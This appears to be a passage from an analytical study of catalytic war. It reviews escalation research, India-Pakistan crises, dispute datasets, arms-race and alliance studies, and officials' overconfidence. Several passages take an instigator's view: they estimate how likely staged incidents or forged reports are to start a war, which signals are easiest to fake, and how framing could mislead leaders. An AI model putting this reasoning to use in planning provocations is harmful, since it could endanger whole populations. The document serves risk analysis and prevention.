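
*Understanding Escalation* (Mazarr, Massicot and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study for the US Army, draws on earlier research and six historical cases to identify 15 factors that raise the risk of escalation. These include casualties that create political pressure, actions that go beyond a response in kind, threats to a rival's leaders, and apparent preparations for a larger attack. Israel's strike near Isfahan avoided most of these. By contrast, the American and Israeli strikes of 28 February 2026 killed Iran's supreme leader, and Iran retaliated the same day.

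Mazarr and colleagues wrote their framework to assess American policy, and say that it does not generate predictions. The framework still suggests that a victim could absorb a single staged incident relatively easily, so an instigator would want it to look like the first move in a larger attack. But that would require other convincing signs, such as troop movements, which the victim could check.

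### Militant attacks on India

Militant groups based in Pakistan have repeatedly attacked India, and five of these attacks led to serious crises or demands for retaliation. These attacks come closest to a series of provocations by a third party.

| Attack | People killed | India's military response | Delay before India struck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament, New Delhi, December 2001 | 9 | Mobilized about 500,000 troops, but did not attack | – |
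| Mumbai, November 2008 | 166 | None | – |
| Uri army base, September 2016 | 19 | Raids across the line dividing Kashmir | 11 days |
| Pulwama, February 2019 | 40 | Air strike near Balakot, in Pakistan | 12 days |
| Pahalgam, April 2025 | 26 | Strikes on nine sites, then on 11 airbases | 15 days |

These attacks only partly resemble catalytic war. India holds the Pakistani state responsible for the groups, and Pakistan denies responsibility. Baliga and Sjöström write that Pakistan's intelligence service, the ISI, sponsored the militants behind the 2001 attack. If they are right, the provocateurs had close ties to one of the two governments, and India was not deceived about where the attacks came from. The militants also may not have wanted a full-scale war. In late 2001, Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, was trying to suppress militant groups and had sent troops to the Afghan border.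 When India mobilized, he moved those troops to the Indian border, which relieved the pressure on the militants. A provocation can therefore succeed for the provocateur without leading to war.

In 2001, India's army needed about three weeks to get into position. This gave Musharraf time to promise action against the militants and the United States time to press both sides. In May 2002, gunmen killed more than 30 people, many of them soldiers' relatives, at an army camp in Kashmir. India came close to attacking, but American diplomats got a new promise from Musharraf to stop militants crossing the border. This is the most impressive case of restraint in the series because the second provocation came when both armies were ready to fight.

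India did not use force after the much deadlier attack on Mumbai in 2008. Shivshankar Menon, its foreign secretary at the time, later wrote that the government had concluded it had more to gain by not attacking. During the crisis, according to the Pakistani newspaper *Dawn*, a hoax caller posing as India's foreign minister threatened Pakistan's president with war. Pakistan put its air force on alert, but the real minister told the US secretary of state that he had not made the call. The hoax is good evidence that a lie can reach a head of state in a crisis and cause a military reaction. But the crisis already existed, and contact through a third country was enough to expose the lie.

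India and Pakistan gave conflicting accounts of Indian attacks in 2016 and 2019. In 2016, India announced that its soldiers had raided militant bases across the Line of Control in Kashmir. Pakistan denied that a raid had taken place, so it had no raid to retaliate for. In 2019, India said its bombs had killed many militants near Balakot, while Pakistan said they had hit an empty hillside. Pakistan responded with air strikes of its own, shot down an Indian jet and captured the pilot. It returned him two days later, which gave both sides a chance to stop.

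India first responded to the 2025 attack diplomatically, blaming Pakistan and suspending a treaty on sharing river water. Shrivastav, in *Operation Sindoor Declassified*, reports that Prime Minister Narendra Modi immediately asked who was responsible and wanted a "big, impactful" response. On 7 May, India struck nine sites that it said militants used. According to Rediff's *How Operation Sindoor Changed Security Doctrine* (2026), India called its strikes measured and non-escalatory, but Pakistan answered with drones and missiles along the whole western border, and India then hit 11 Pakistani airbases. The fighting stopped on 10 May.

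India and Pakistan still disagree about why the fighting stopped. CNA's *One year after India-Pakistan clash, a fragile truce holds amid rising risks* reports that India credits talks between the two militaries, while Pakistan endorses President Trump's claim that he mediated. This makes it hard to know whether the two countries could end the next crisis without American help. The fighting also stayed well below 1,000 battle deaths, the usual threshold for a war. The Week's *Indian soldiers killed in action during Operation Sindoor* (2026) reports that India named six service personnel who had died, and Pakistan also put its military deaths far below the threshold.

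India's responses have grown stronger since 2008. In 2016 it sent ground troops a short distance into Pakistani-controlled Kashmir, in 2019 it bombed one place in Pakistan itself, and in 2025 it struck many, including targets in Punjab for the first time since 1971. The Hindustan Times' *The thin red line* calls the 2025 fighting arguably the most intense since the Kargil war of 1999. A change of government in 2014 and more accurate long-range weapons explain this growth better than the number of victims does, since Mumbai was the deadliest attack and had the weakest response. India did not respond any faster, however, so there was still time for investigation and diplomacy before each first strike.

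After the fighting, India announced that it would treat any future terrorist attack as an act of war and no longer distinguish between militants and the states that support them. NDTV's *How India's Defence Spending Surged, Strategy Shifted Post Op Sindoor* reports that the next defence budget was 15 per cent larger. Outlook India's *What India's Post Op-Sindoor Strategy Means For Pakistan* (2026) finds that there is now less room for talks. Taken literally, the new policy would help an instigator, who would no longer have to persuade India that Pakistan's leaders had ordered an attack. In practice, India has kept some discretion. A car explosion in Delhi in November 2025 killed more than a dozen people, and the government called it terrorism but did not strike Pakistan.

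### How much a run of peaceful outcomes can prove

Readers cannot use the first table to estimate how often deadly incidents lead to war, because it lists only those that did not. The same 14 incidents would appear in it whether two similar incidents had led to war, a rate of 12.5 per cent (two in 16), or ten had, a rate of 42 per cent (ten in 24). People also remember the most dangerous incidents, which skews the list, so a typical border shooting is probably less likely to lead to war than these were.

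A better test would start with a complete list of incidents, compiled without regard to their outcomes. Datasets of militarized disputes try to provide such a list. Even if none of the listed incidents had led to war, considerable doubt about the risk would remain. If each incident independently leads to war with probability r, the chance that none of n incidents does so is (1 − r)^n. This chance falls to 5 per cent when r is about 3/n, so statisticians use 3/n as a rough upper limit on the risk after n cases without a failure. For 30 incidents without a war, the limit is 10 per cent.

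Romania has kept a similar list, which recorded 28 breaches of its airspace by Russian drones from 2022 to the Galați incident. None led to war, so the upper limit on the chance of war is again about 10 per cent per breach. The true figure must be far lower, since most of the drones hurt nobody and neither government wanted to fight the other. The count alone cannot establish a lower limit, so any stronger claim has to rest on knowledge of the two governments and their aims.

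The 3/n approximation is too crude for the five attacks on India, but the exact formula gives an upper limit of 45 per cent. The five outcomes are also not independent, because India's leaders remembered how earlier attacks had ended. If the risk of full-scale war had been 5 per cent after the first attack and had risen by five percentage points each time, reaching 25 per cent in 2025, there would still have been a 44 per cent chance that all five would pass without such a war. The record is therefore consistent with a growing danger.

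An instigator might be able to try more than once. If each staged incident had an independent 3 per cent chance of causing a war, ten would have a 26 per cent chance of causing at least one. But the attempts would be independent only if no government noticed the pattern. Rivals who discovered that someone was trying to make them fight would have a reason to talk to each other.

### Absorption that did not last

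The apparent restraint between Iran and Israel in the summer of 2024 did not last. On 1 October, after Israel had killed several of Iran's allies and an Iranian general, Iran fired about 200 ballistic missiles at Israel. On 26 October, Israel attacked 20 locations in and around Iran. American and Israeli officials said the strikes destroyed all of Iran's long-range air-defence batteries, though Iran admitted only minor to moderate damage. On 13 June 2025, 14 months after Iran's first attack in April 2024, Israel began a 12-day war. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *What happened during the 2025 Israel-Iran war?* (2026) counts 28 deaths in Israel. A second war began eight months later, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Conflict With Iran* still classed the conflict as worsening in September 2026.

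The exchange of April 2024 did not trigger either war. Israel attacked in 2025 mainly to damage Iran's nuclear and missile programmes, but the exchanges of 2024 probably made that decision easier. They ended the two countries' long avoidance of open attacks on each other's territory and, if the American and Israeli claims about October are accurate, left Iran much less able to defend itself. In the bargaining model, weaker Iranian defences would raise Israel's chance of winning and lower its expected losses. A researcher who followed the case for only six months would therefore record an absorbed incident and miss the early step towards war that would be visible after two years.

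Events moved faster between Thailand and Cambodia. In November 2025, a landmine wounded four Thai soldiers, and Thailand suspended a peace agreement. TRT World's *Deadly Cambodia–Thailand border clash heightens tensions* (2025) reports that a clash two days later killed a Cambodian civilian and that each army accused the other of firing first. The two sides de-escalated, but heavy fighting resumed in December and continued until a ceasefire on the 27th.

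Thailand and Cambodia showed more restraint after the ceasefire. When Cambodian fire injured a Thai soldier in January 2026, Thailand contacted the Cambodian side at once and did not shoot back, according to The Nation Thailand's *Thailand condemns Cambodian fire into Thai territory in Chong Bok* (2026). In February, Thai troops did return fire after a grenade landed near a patrol. The Nation Thailand's *Cambodia fires grenade in Si Sa Ket, Thailand responds with M79* (2026) reports that the Thai army then suggested that newly arrived Cambodian soldiers had made a mistake. The two armies had fought in December, so their later restraint probably owed more to the new agreement and their recent losses than to a lasting habit of tolerating incidents.

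Restraint may encourage further incidents. Euronews' *NATO's deterrence 'weakened' by lack of response to Russian attacks* (2026) argues that NATO has damaged its credibility by failing to respond. After the strike on Galați, Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy chair of Russia's Security Council, warned that drones would continue to stray into European countries. The growing number of breaches is only weak evidence for the argument, because Russia has also been launching far more drones at Ukraine, including 232 on the night of the Galați strike. After drones entered Poland, however, NATO did set up an air-defence mission from Finland to Turkey, according to Mandiner's *Mit jelent a NATO negyedik cikkelye, amit Románia emleget?* (2026). If governments come to believe that restraint invites more incidents, they may respond more forcefully to the next one, even if a third party staged it.

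## Statistical studies of disputes, arms races and war

To find out how often incidents lead to war, political scientists have tried to record every dispute or crisis over a long period and compare those that became wars with those that did not.

### The two main datasets

The Correlates of War Project's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)* covers 1816 to 2014. An act counts only if one state directs it at another's government, forces, property or territory. Coders group related incidents into a single dispute. For 2002 to 2010, they found new disputes by searching news stories.

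Gibler and Miller (2023) count at least 2,588 errors in the original list of disputes and offer a corrected version in *The Militarized Interstate Confrontation (MIC) Codebook*. Some of these errors count the same events twice. For example, the original lists a separate dispute between Germany and Belgium from November 1939 to the German invasion in May 1940, but also counts Belgium as a participant in the Second World War from August 1939. The original team replied in *The Militarized Interstate Dispute Dataset* that the corrections made little difference to the core findings of two published studies. Random errors usually blur a pattern without reversing it, but double counting adds cases from the world wars in particular, and these cases have had a large effect on research about arms races.

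The International Crisis Behavior Project instead records crises, in which a government must also have perceived a threat to its basic values. Its latest dataset lists 512 crises between 1918 and 2021, or about five a year, roughly half the rate at which Gibler and Miller record disputes. A minor border violation can count as a dispute without alarming any government enough to count as a crisis. Conflicts that meet both definitions tend to be more severe than those that meet only one.

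### How many disputes become wars

According to *Project compiles 200 years of conflict data* (2023), a University of Alabama press release about the corrected data, there were about 1,900 recorded disputes between states from 1816 to 2014. Of these, 80 to 90, or between 4 and 5 per cent, became wars with more than 1,000 military deaths. The disputes included about 30,000 separate threats, displays and uses of force, or roughly 350 for every war, though many of these took place during the wars themselves.

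The share that became wars must be higher among disputes in which soldiers died, since this group includes every war and many other disputes killed nobody. If three quarters of all disputes caused no deaths, about 18 per cent of the fatal ones would have become wars. This was long difficult to study because the original data often lacked death tolls. If coders knew only that between 20 and 30 soldiers had died, they could not tell whether the toll was above or below a cut-off of 25, so they left the entry blank. Gibler and Miller (2024), in *The Militarized Interstate Confrontation Dataset, 1816-2014*, replaced such blanks with a minimum and a maximum.

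An instigator could not judge how dangerous a staged killing would be from even a precise figure for fatal disputes, because the death toll covers the whole dispute. A quarrel in which nobody died until one side invaded counts as a fatal dispute that became a war. To estimate the effect of a first killing, researchers would have to put the events within each dispute in order and see what followed the killing.

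The total of 512 crises cannot give a comparable rate either, because the crisis project includes crises that arose during wars, such as a sudden threat of defeat, and these cannot have become wars. A researcher would first have to remove them and decide whether a crisis that began with an invasion had become a war or had been one from the start.

### Territory, rivalry and the steps to war

The average rate combines disputes that differ greatly. The political scientist John Vasquez argued that wars between states of similar strength usually begin with a quarrel over territory, which becomes more dangerous as each side takes steps it regards as prudent, such as arming, finding allies and taking a harder line in each new confrontation. Miller (2025), a co-author of the corrected data who trained in this school, explains that these steps prepare both states for combat, increase their mistrust,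 strengthen hard-liners at home and close off peaceful ways to end the dispute.

Paul Senese and Vasquez tested the argument in *The Steps to War* (2008). They found that disputes over territory were more likely to become wars than disputes over other issues, and that the risk rose further if the two states were rivals, had already had several disputes or were arming against each other. The pattern was clearer before 1945 than during the Cold War.

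Geographic evidence supports the same conclusion. Fearon (1997) notes in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* that 59 of 67 interstate wars since 1815, or 88 per cent, were between states that shared a border or had less than 150 miles of water between them. Vasquez attributes this to a human sense of territory. Fearon thinks it is partly because neighbours are easier to attack, though he accepts that they may simply have more to quarrel about.

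An instigator could not create a territorial claim or decades of earlier disputes within a few weeks, so it could only use these findings to choose where to act. Of the conditions that Senese and Vasquez studied, an arms build-up is probably the easiest to fake.

### Do arms races lead to war?

Some governments arm because they believe strength keeps the peace, but in the spiral model arming can make war more likely. In *Arms Races and Escalation*, Wallace (1979) examined 99 disputes and found that 23 of the 28 that followed an arms race became wars, compared with three of the other 71. This seemed to settle the matter in favour of the spiral model. Wallace suggested that arms races were at least an early warning of war.

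Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, tried to replicate this result and could not. Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tested many combinations of the competing measures and lists of disputes. Miller has since repeated the comparison with the corrected data on disputes between rivals. The table gives one result from each study, with Diehl's and Sample's figures as Miller reproduces them.

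| Study | Disputes after an arms race that became wars | Other disputes that became wars |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |
| Miller | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) |

Wallace's figures differ from the others for two main reasons. The first is his measure of an arms race. He multiplied the growth rates of the two states' military spending, intending the result to be high only if both were arming quickly. But if one state's spending grows by 32 per cent a year and the other's by 2 per cent, the product is the same as if both grew by 8 per cent. Miller points out that Wallace's index could therefore count one state's build-up as a race. Diehl instead counted an arms race only when both states' spending grew faster than a set threshold.

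The second reason is that Wallace split large wars into pairs of states. If three states that have been arming go to war with four others that have done the same, this method can count one war as 12 cases of an arms race leading to war. Most of his supporting evidence came from the two world wars. He even counted the Soviet Union and Japan in 1945, years into the Second World War.

Diehl's result is too imprecise to show that arms races make no difference. If they made none, about 1.8 of his 13 arms-race disputes should have become wars, and three did. (Another account of his study gives 12 such disputes, which hardly changes the result.) A gap of about one war could easily be chance, but with so few cases the true rate of escalation to war could be anywhere from about 5 to 54 per cent. Horn, who also avoided splitting the wars into pairs, found that nine of 15 disputes with six-year arms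 races became wars, as did six of 13 with twelve-year ones.

Sample's larger set of disputes makes chance a much less likely explanation. If arms races and war were unrelated, about 6.4 of her 53 arms-race disputes should have become wars, but 14 did. A gap this large would arise by chance about three times in 10,000 if the disputes were independent. She also reports that the link was positive and statistically significant with every measure and every list of disputes she tried, and that removing the contested pairs from the world wars made little difference.

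Miller's figures are close to Sample's, but he is still revising his measure of build-ups and warns against using it uncritically. He also counts pairs of states, so his 200 "wars" include many pairs from the same wars. Arms races may make war more likely, but only 20 of these 200 pairs had been in one beforehand, and about four in five disputes that followed an arms race did not become wars.

### Selection and common causes

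All four comparisons begin with states already in a dispute. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, argue that this made it impossible to test whether arms races deter. A state that sees its rival arming may decide not to start a dispute, and a list of disputes leaves out such cases of successful deterrence.

An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose 100 pairs of rivals are arming and another 100 are not. The arming pairs have ten disputes, three of which become wars, and the other pairs have 40, four of which become wars. Among the disputes, arms races seem to triple the risk of war, from 10 to 30 per cent. But only three of the arming pairs have gone to war, compared with four of the others, so the arms races may have prevented a war.

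Gibler and colleagues therefore identified arms races among rivals without first looking for disputes. They found that rivals in an arms race had more disputes and more wars than other rivals, which is hard to reconcile with the view that arming usually deters. This is better evidence than the earlier comparisons, but it cannot show that the weapons themselves caused the wars.

Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, had already asked whether the link between arms races and war was direct, indirect or spurious. It would be spurious if the same quarrels led states both to arm and to fight. Suppose that territorial disputes become wars 20 per cent of the time and other disputes 4 per cent of the time, whether or not anyone is arming. Suppose also that 80 per cent of arms-race disputes are about territory, but only 25 per cent of the rest are. Then 17 per cent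 of arms-race disputes will become wars, compared with 8 per cent of the rest, so arms races will appear to double the risk of war even though they have no effect on it.

Some evidence supports a common cause of this kind. *Uncertainty, salient stakes, and the causes of conventional arms races* reports that arms races are most likely where states compete over something important and are uncertain about each other. Rider, Michael Findley and Diehl (2011), in *Just Part of the Game?*, found that arms races were associated with war between established rivals but not between other states. A build-up may be dangerous only when the two sides already expect the worst of each other. The worst rivalries may also produce both arms races and wars.

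The association between arms races and war is now fairly well established, with disputes escalating at roughly two to three times the usual rate, but its cause is not. Nioutsikos thinks research on the subject has reached a stalemate because whether a mutual build-up counts as an arms race depends on the states' motives, which are hard to measure. Two neighbours that both buy tanks because of a third country are not racing each other, but their budgets may look the same as if they were.

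### Fearon's test of the offence-defence balance

Jervis and others argued that wars are more likely when attacking is easier than defending. Fearon tested this by comparing wars between great powers in two periods. There were 20 such wars from 1648 to 1789, or 0.14 a year, and only four from 1815 to 1913, or 0.04 a year.

Fearon judged whether attack or defence had the advantage by how long and how decisive the wars were, since wars between equals should be long and indecisive if defence is strong. The median war involving a great power lasted four years in the earlier period, when armies spent much of their time besieging fortresses, and less than ten months in the later one. Napoleon had shown how a mass army could reach an enemy's capital, and railways later made such armies faster. War was therefore less common when attack was stronger, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

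He suggests that the danger of total defeat made rulers more cautious. Suppose a state values its share of the territory at the square root of that share, so that losing everything hurts much more than winning everything helps. If war brings total victory or total defeat with equal chances, the state would accept as little as a quarter of the territory rather than fight. If victory, defeat and a stalemate that leaves it half the territory are equally likely, it would insist on about 32 per cent. Two such states therefore have a wider bargaining range when stalemate is impossible.

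Fearon calls his comparison a first cut. The periods differed in more than the offence-defence balance. The French Revolution changed how rulers justified their power, and the 1815 peace settlement resolved many of the quarrels behind earlier wars. The wars that governments chose to fight may also be a poor guide to the balance. If nineteenth-century leaders started wars only when they expected to win quickly, their wars would be short even if attacking was usually difficult. Two other facts favour the standard theory. Neighbours fight far more often than distant states, and great powers have mostly avoided fighting each other since the invention of nuclear weapons, which make conquest extremely dangerous.

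In *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Trager (2024) agrees with the standard theory about how often wars occur when attack has a large advantage, but argues that these wars tend to be smaller and shorter. He argues that states fare worst when the advantage is moderate, because they have to spend heavily on deterrence and their wars are more destructive. The disagreement makes it hard to predict how two governments would react if an instigator convinced them that a new weapon favoured the attacker. They might rush to strike first or become more afraid of losing everything.

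### From real build-ups to false reports

The datasets leave out incidents that governments kept secret or nobody wrote down. Gibler and Miller also exclude any act they cannot date to a particular month. Wars are much harder to overlook, so the true rate of escalation is probably lower than the recorded one. If coders had missed as many disputes as they found, only a little over 2 per cent would have become wars. Coders might also have believed a forged attribution and recorded the attack as the framed state's act.

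In the arms races these studies cover, both states spent more on their forces for several years. Such spending buys weapons that change what each side could win by fighting, and it gives soldiers and arms makers a stake in the dispute. A false report of a build-up changes only what one government believes. It could lead to the kind of arms race that Wallace and his successors studied only if it frightened that government into arming and the rival then did the same.

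Miller's figures allow a rough, generous estimate of the effect. About 4 per cent of the disputes in his data followed an arms race. Suppose a forged report raised that share to 14 per cent for one pair of rivals, and that arms races caused the whole difference between 8 and 21 per cent. The forgery would then raise the risk that their next dispute became a war by about 1.3 percentage points.

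## Studies of alliances and the widening of local wars

An instigator who wanted a war among great powers might try to start a small one and rely on alliances to spread it. The obvious precedent is 1914, when Austria declared war on Serbia on 28 July, a month after the Sarajevo assassination, and a week later Germany, Russia, France and Britain were at war too. Political scientists disagree about how often alliances spread local wars.

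Entanglement means that an alliance draws a state into a conflict it would otherwise have avoided. Entrapment is the narrower case in which an ally's aggressive behaviour draws the state in. Lind (2016), in *Article Review 52*, notes that scholars often use the two words interchangeably, and credits the distinction to Tongfi Kim. In chain-ganging, allies depend on each other so heavily that when one goes to war the others feel they have to follow, like prisoners shackled together.

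### The alliance dilemma

Glenn Snyder's *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984) sets out the basic problem a state faces in deciding how firmly to support an ally. If the state promises too much, the ally may take risks and drag it into a war, but an ally promised too little may fear abandonment and make its own arrangements with the rival. Firm support may also frighten the rival and start a conflict spiral, while concessions to the rival may convince the ally that the state is deserting it.

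Peh, Park and Paik (2026) report that weaker allies usually worry more about abandonment, because they need the help, and stronger ones more about entrapment. An instigator could try to exploit either fear. If a government came to believe that its ally was planning a reckless attack, it would probably try to restrain the ally. But a forged report that the ally was about to defect might lead the government to offer more support than was prudent, or to seek its own settlement with the rival.

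### The chain of 1914

Chain-ganging has an opposite, buck-passing, in which states leave others to bear the burden of stopping an aggressor. The theorist Kenneth Waltz argued that a world of several great powers is prone to both, and gave the First World War as an example of chain-ganging and the Second as an example of buck-passing. Christensen and Snyder (1990), in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, object that a theory cannot explain a policy if it fits the opposite policy equally well. (This is Jack Snyder, not Glenn.)

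In their view, the outcome depends on whether leaders think attackers or defenders have the advantage. If leaders expect quick conquests, they fear that an ally will collapse before help arrives, so they promise unconditional support and prepare to fight from the first day. If they expect a long stalemate, they can risk waiting, because the ally will probably hold out and even a victorious aggressor will end the war weaker. All this assumes powers of roughly equal strength. A superpower does not need small allies to survive, so it has less reason to follow them into a war.

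Germany's war plan was the main link between a war in Eastern Europe and a war in the west. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of staff during the Franco-Prussian War, later concluded that Germany could protect Austria with a limited attack on Russia while defending against France. If France chose not to attack, the war might stay in Eastern Europe. Alfred von Schlieffen, who became chief of staff in 1891, believed that the French would break through these defences, so he planned to defeat France first. From then on, a war with Russia meant a war with France. The plan also left few German troops facing Russia, which made Germany more dependent on Austria's army and more willing to take risks for Austria.

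France became more willing to back Russia in the Balkans between 1909 and 1912. It gave Russia very little support over Bosnia in 1909, and Russia gave France equally little in a confrontation with Germany over Morocco in 1911. French leaders then decided that being abandoned by Russia was more dangerous than being dragged into its quarrels. When Austria mobilized part of its army in November 1912, the French prime minister, Raymond Poincaré, told the Russian ambassador that "if Russia goes to war, France will also." The French defence minister reproached the Russian military attaché for Russia's weak response. Some French officials thought a war that began in the Balkans would be the best kind, since Russia would certainly take part.

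Russia could have left the early fighting to France ("buck-passing"), because Germany planned to attack France first. As late as 1910, Russian officers wanted to finish mobilizing before they attacked, which would have taken two weeks longer than the French mobilization. They later feared that France would fall quickly and leave Germany free to turn its whole army on Russia. In August 1914 Russia therefore invaded East Prussia before its forces were ready, and lost an army of 100,000 men at Tannenberg.

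Anyone who had tried to predict the First World War from the treaties alone would have been wrong about both Britain and Italy. Britain, protected by the Channel and a strong navy, initially committed only about four divisions. It made a much larger effort only in 1916, when France was close to exhaustion. Italy had a treaty with Germany and Austria but stayed out in 1914 and joined the other side the following year.

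In the late 1930s, by contrast, leaders remembered the trench warfare of the First World War and expected defenders to hold. Stalin thought France and Britain could resist Germany for a long time without his help, and the French collapse in 1940 astonished him.

Christensen and Snyder call these beliefs a sufficient explanation for the difference between the two periods. This is a strong claim to rest on only two wars, especially the ones they set out to explain. Britain's caution supports the claim, since Britain faced the same crisis and weapons as France and Russia but was much harder to invade. France supports it less clearly, because they attribute its new firmness primarily to a growing belief that war with Germany was almost inevitable, and treat faith in the offensive as a further influence. They also mention that leaders in the 1930s may have avoided tight alliances because they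 blamed such alliances for the war in 1914. They found little evidence of this, but had not looked very hard.

### How often allies drag each other into war

Kim (2011) argued that alliances entangle states but seldom entrap them. The most detailed count concerns the United States, which has signed defence pacts with more than 60 countries since the Second World War. *The Myth of Entangling Alliances* (Beckley 2015) examines 188 militarized disputes involving the United States from 1948 to 2010 and finds some evidence of entanglement in 18 of them, just under 10 per cent. These 18 disputes belong to five conflicts: the Taiwan Strait crises of 1954 and 1995–96, the Vietnam War, and the interventions in Bosnia and Kosovo.

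Beckley considers even these five doubtful, because the United States had other reasons to act or kept its support for allies within limits. He also finds at least four cases in which allies kept the United States from escalating, and seven in which it restrained an ally or failed to honour a commitment. He describes four ways in which American leaders have protected their freedom to stay out:

- They write loopholes into treaties.
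- They avoid carrying out promises that become too costly.
- They keep many allies, whose demands partly offset each other.
- They make some commitments explicit, both to deter enemies and to gain leverage over allies.

When the United States has overreached, Beckley blames its own leaders for defining national interests too broadly and exaggerating threats.

Lind objects that Beckley defines entanglement too narrowly. He looks for wars that the United States fought against its national interest, but an alliance can change what leaders think the national interest is. American officials argued that the United States had to fight in Vietnam to remain credible to Japan and NATO. Beckley replies that NATO allies did not want the United States to intervene, so he treats the war as an American mistake. Lind counts fighting to preserve the credibility of alliances as entanglement, whether or not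 the allies asked for it.

Lind also points out that Beckley closely examined only the 18 suspect disputes. The other 170 include the Korean War, although American officials in 1950 gave the defence of Japan and the confidence of Western Europe among their reasons to fight. Concern about Berlin likewise shaped American policy in the Cuban missile crisis. If Lind is right, the exceptions to Beckley's finding include America's worst wars of the Cold War and the crises that came closest to nuclear war. She accepts, though, that his method may understate how free the United States was to stay out of its allies' wars, because a list of American disputes omits every war that an ally fought without American involvement.

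Lind seems right about the causes of these wars, but that does not make them easier to engineer. The United States had no alliance with South Korea in 1950. Before the war that year, the secretary of state, Dean Acheson, had publicly left South Korea outside the line that American forces would defend. An instigator who relied on treaties or public statements would have expected the United States to stay out.

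Alexander Lanoszka has studied the August 2008 war between Russia and Georgia as a possible case of entrapment. Georgia had no defence treaty with the United States, but it had sent troops to Iraq, and NATO had promised that April that it would one day become a member. After Georgian forces attacked the capital of the separatist region of South Ossetia, Russia invaded. The United States flew the Georgian soldiers home from Iraq and sent aid, but did not fight. A retrospective in War on the Rocks emphasizes miscalculation and America's inability to stop events. Washington's failure to restrain Georgia did not oblige it to fight for Georgia. A single case cannot show what would have happened if Georgia had already been in NATO.

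### Why large wars still follow alliances

Studies that begin with large wars give a different impression. Vasquez and Rundlett (2016), in *Alliances as a Necessary Condition of Multiparty Wars*, argue that a war would not grow beyond two parties without alliances. According to Peace Science Digest's *Are Alliances a Prerequisite for Multiparty War?*, 95 per cent of the participants in the First World War and all of those in the Second already had alliances. Previous rivalries and shared borders were not necessary in the same way.

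These percentages would be less impressive if most of the states that stayed out also had allies. Nor do they show that the alliances caused states to join, since governments often sign treaties because they already expect to fight. Still, the finding is compatible with Beckley's, because the two studies measure different things. Suppose that allies of a state at war face 1,000 decisions about whether to join it, and do so 5 per cent of the time. States with no such tie face 10,000 decisions and join 0.02 per cent of the time. The allies then account for 50 of the 52 states that join, or 96 per cent, even though 95 per cent of their decisions were to stay out. (The numbers are invented.)

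The effect of an alliance also depends on what its members promise. Leeds (2003), in *Do Alliances Deter Aggression?*, argues that potential attackers can learn from treaties who is likely to intervene. She finds that a promise to defend the target makes an attack less likely, while a promise to help the attacker or stay neutral makes one more likely. The pact between Hitler and Stalin in August 1939 included a promise of neutrality, and Germany invaded Poland nine days later. Benson, Bentley and Ray (2013), in *Ally provocateur*, also distinguish alliances that deter attacks from those that embolden their own members.

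Johnson and Leeds later examined defence agreements from 1816 to 2001. *Study shows that defensive military alliances enhance peace* (2011) reports that states with defence pacts were less likely to be attacked and no more likely to attack others. Kenwick, Vasquez and Powers contend instead that defensive alliances provoke conflict. *When Do Defensive Alliances Provoke Rather than Deter?* reanalyses the data from both sides and finds suggestive evidence that such alliances provoke only states without a recent history of conflict or alliances, and deter the rest. Old rivals are easier for an instigator to frighten, but if this finding is correct, they are also the states that defensive alliances are most likely to deter.

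### The odds of spreading a war on purpose

An instigator who wants a wider war needs each additional ally to decide to join. Suppose the instigator has a 10 per cent chance of starting a small war, which would become a great war only if five more governments joined, each with a 60 per cent chance of doing so. If their decisions are independent, the chance of a great war is 0.1 × 0.6⁵, or about 0.8 per cent. Once the small war has begun, the chance that all five join is about 8 per cent. Allies can also help each other check the facts, as they did after the explosion at Przewodów.

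In 1914 the decisions were far from independent. Several governments believed that the first battles would settle the war. Germany's plan to attack France as soon as it was at war with Russia also left France little choice. Suppose that the five governments share an outlook. Half the time they all expect a quick and decisive war, and each joins with a probability of 95 per cent. Otherwise they expect a stalemate, and each joins with a probability of 25 per cent. Each government still has a 60 per cent chance of joining overall, but the chance that all five join after the small war begins rises from 8 per cent with independent decisions to 39 per cent. If the instigator could wait until they expected a quick war, the chance would be 77 per cent.

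A great war may also start without every ally joining, as in 1914, when Italy stayed out. If any four of the five governments are enough, the chance that a small war grows into a great one is 34 per cent if they decide independently and 50 per cent if they share an outlook.

A war could also spread through more commitments now than in the past. The Atlantic Council's *Entangling Alliances* (2022) finds that standing alliances are increasing in number, admitting new members and cooperating more closely. Its author says he expected the opposite in 2004. Most of these alliances are presumably defensive, so on Leeds's evidence they should also prevent some of the small wars that an instigator would need.

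An instigator would have to know what leaders believed about war to take advantage of a shared outlook, and those beliefs can differ greatly from the military facts. Christensen and Snyder conclude that leaders were almost exactly wrong before both world wars. An analyst who correctly judged that defenders had the advantage in 1914 would have expected the allies to hold back, while one who judged the late 1930s as accurately would have expected them to rush to each other's aid.

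## Surveys and survey experiments on overconfidence, anger and audience costs

Leaders before both world wars were sure how the fighting would go, and most were wrong. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman 2025) measures how common such overconfidence is among officials today. Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO members and partner countries who were studying at four military colleges.

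Each official assessed 30 to 40 statements, estimating the chance that each was true. Most concerned facts that Friedman could check at once, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, but some were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022.

### Overconfidence among officials

Statements that officials gave a 90 per cent chance of being true were true only 57 per cent of the time, and those they gave a 10 per cent chance were true 32 per cent of the time. When they claimed to be completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. The statements they thought more likely were true more often, but 68 per cent of the officials would have scored better by answering "50 per cent" to every question. Officers and civilians were both overconfident, and their forecasts were worse than their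 answers about facts.

The officials also leaned towards believing whatever statement they saw. Friedman asked half of them how likely it was that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram since 2010, and the other half how likely the reverse was. The average answers to such pairs should add up to 100 per cent, but they added up to 110. This could help a forger, because if a minister asks only how likely it is that B is preparing an attack, the answer will probably be too high. Friedman recommends comparing several explanations instead. In 2002, American analysts concluded that Iraq was importing aluminium tubes to enrich uranium, but the tubes were for ordinary rockets.

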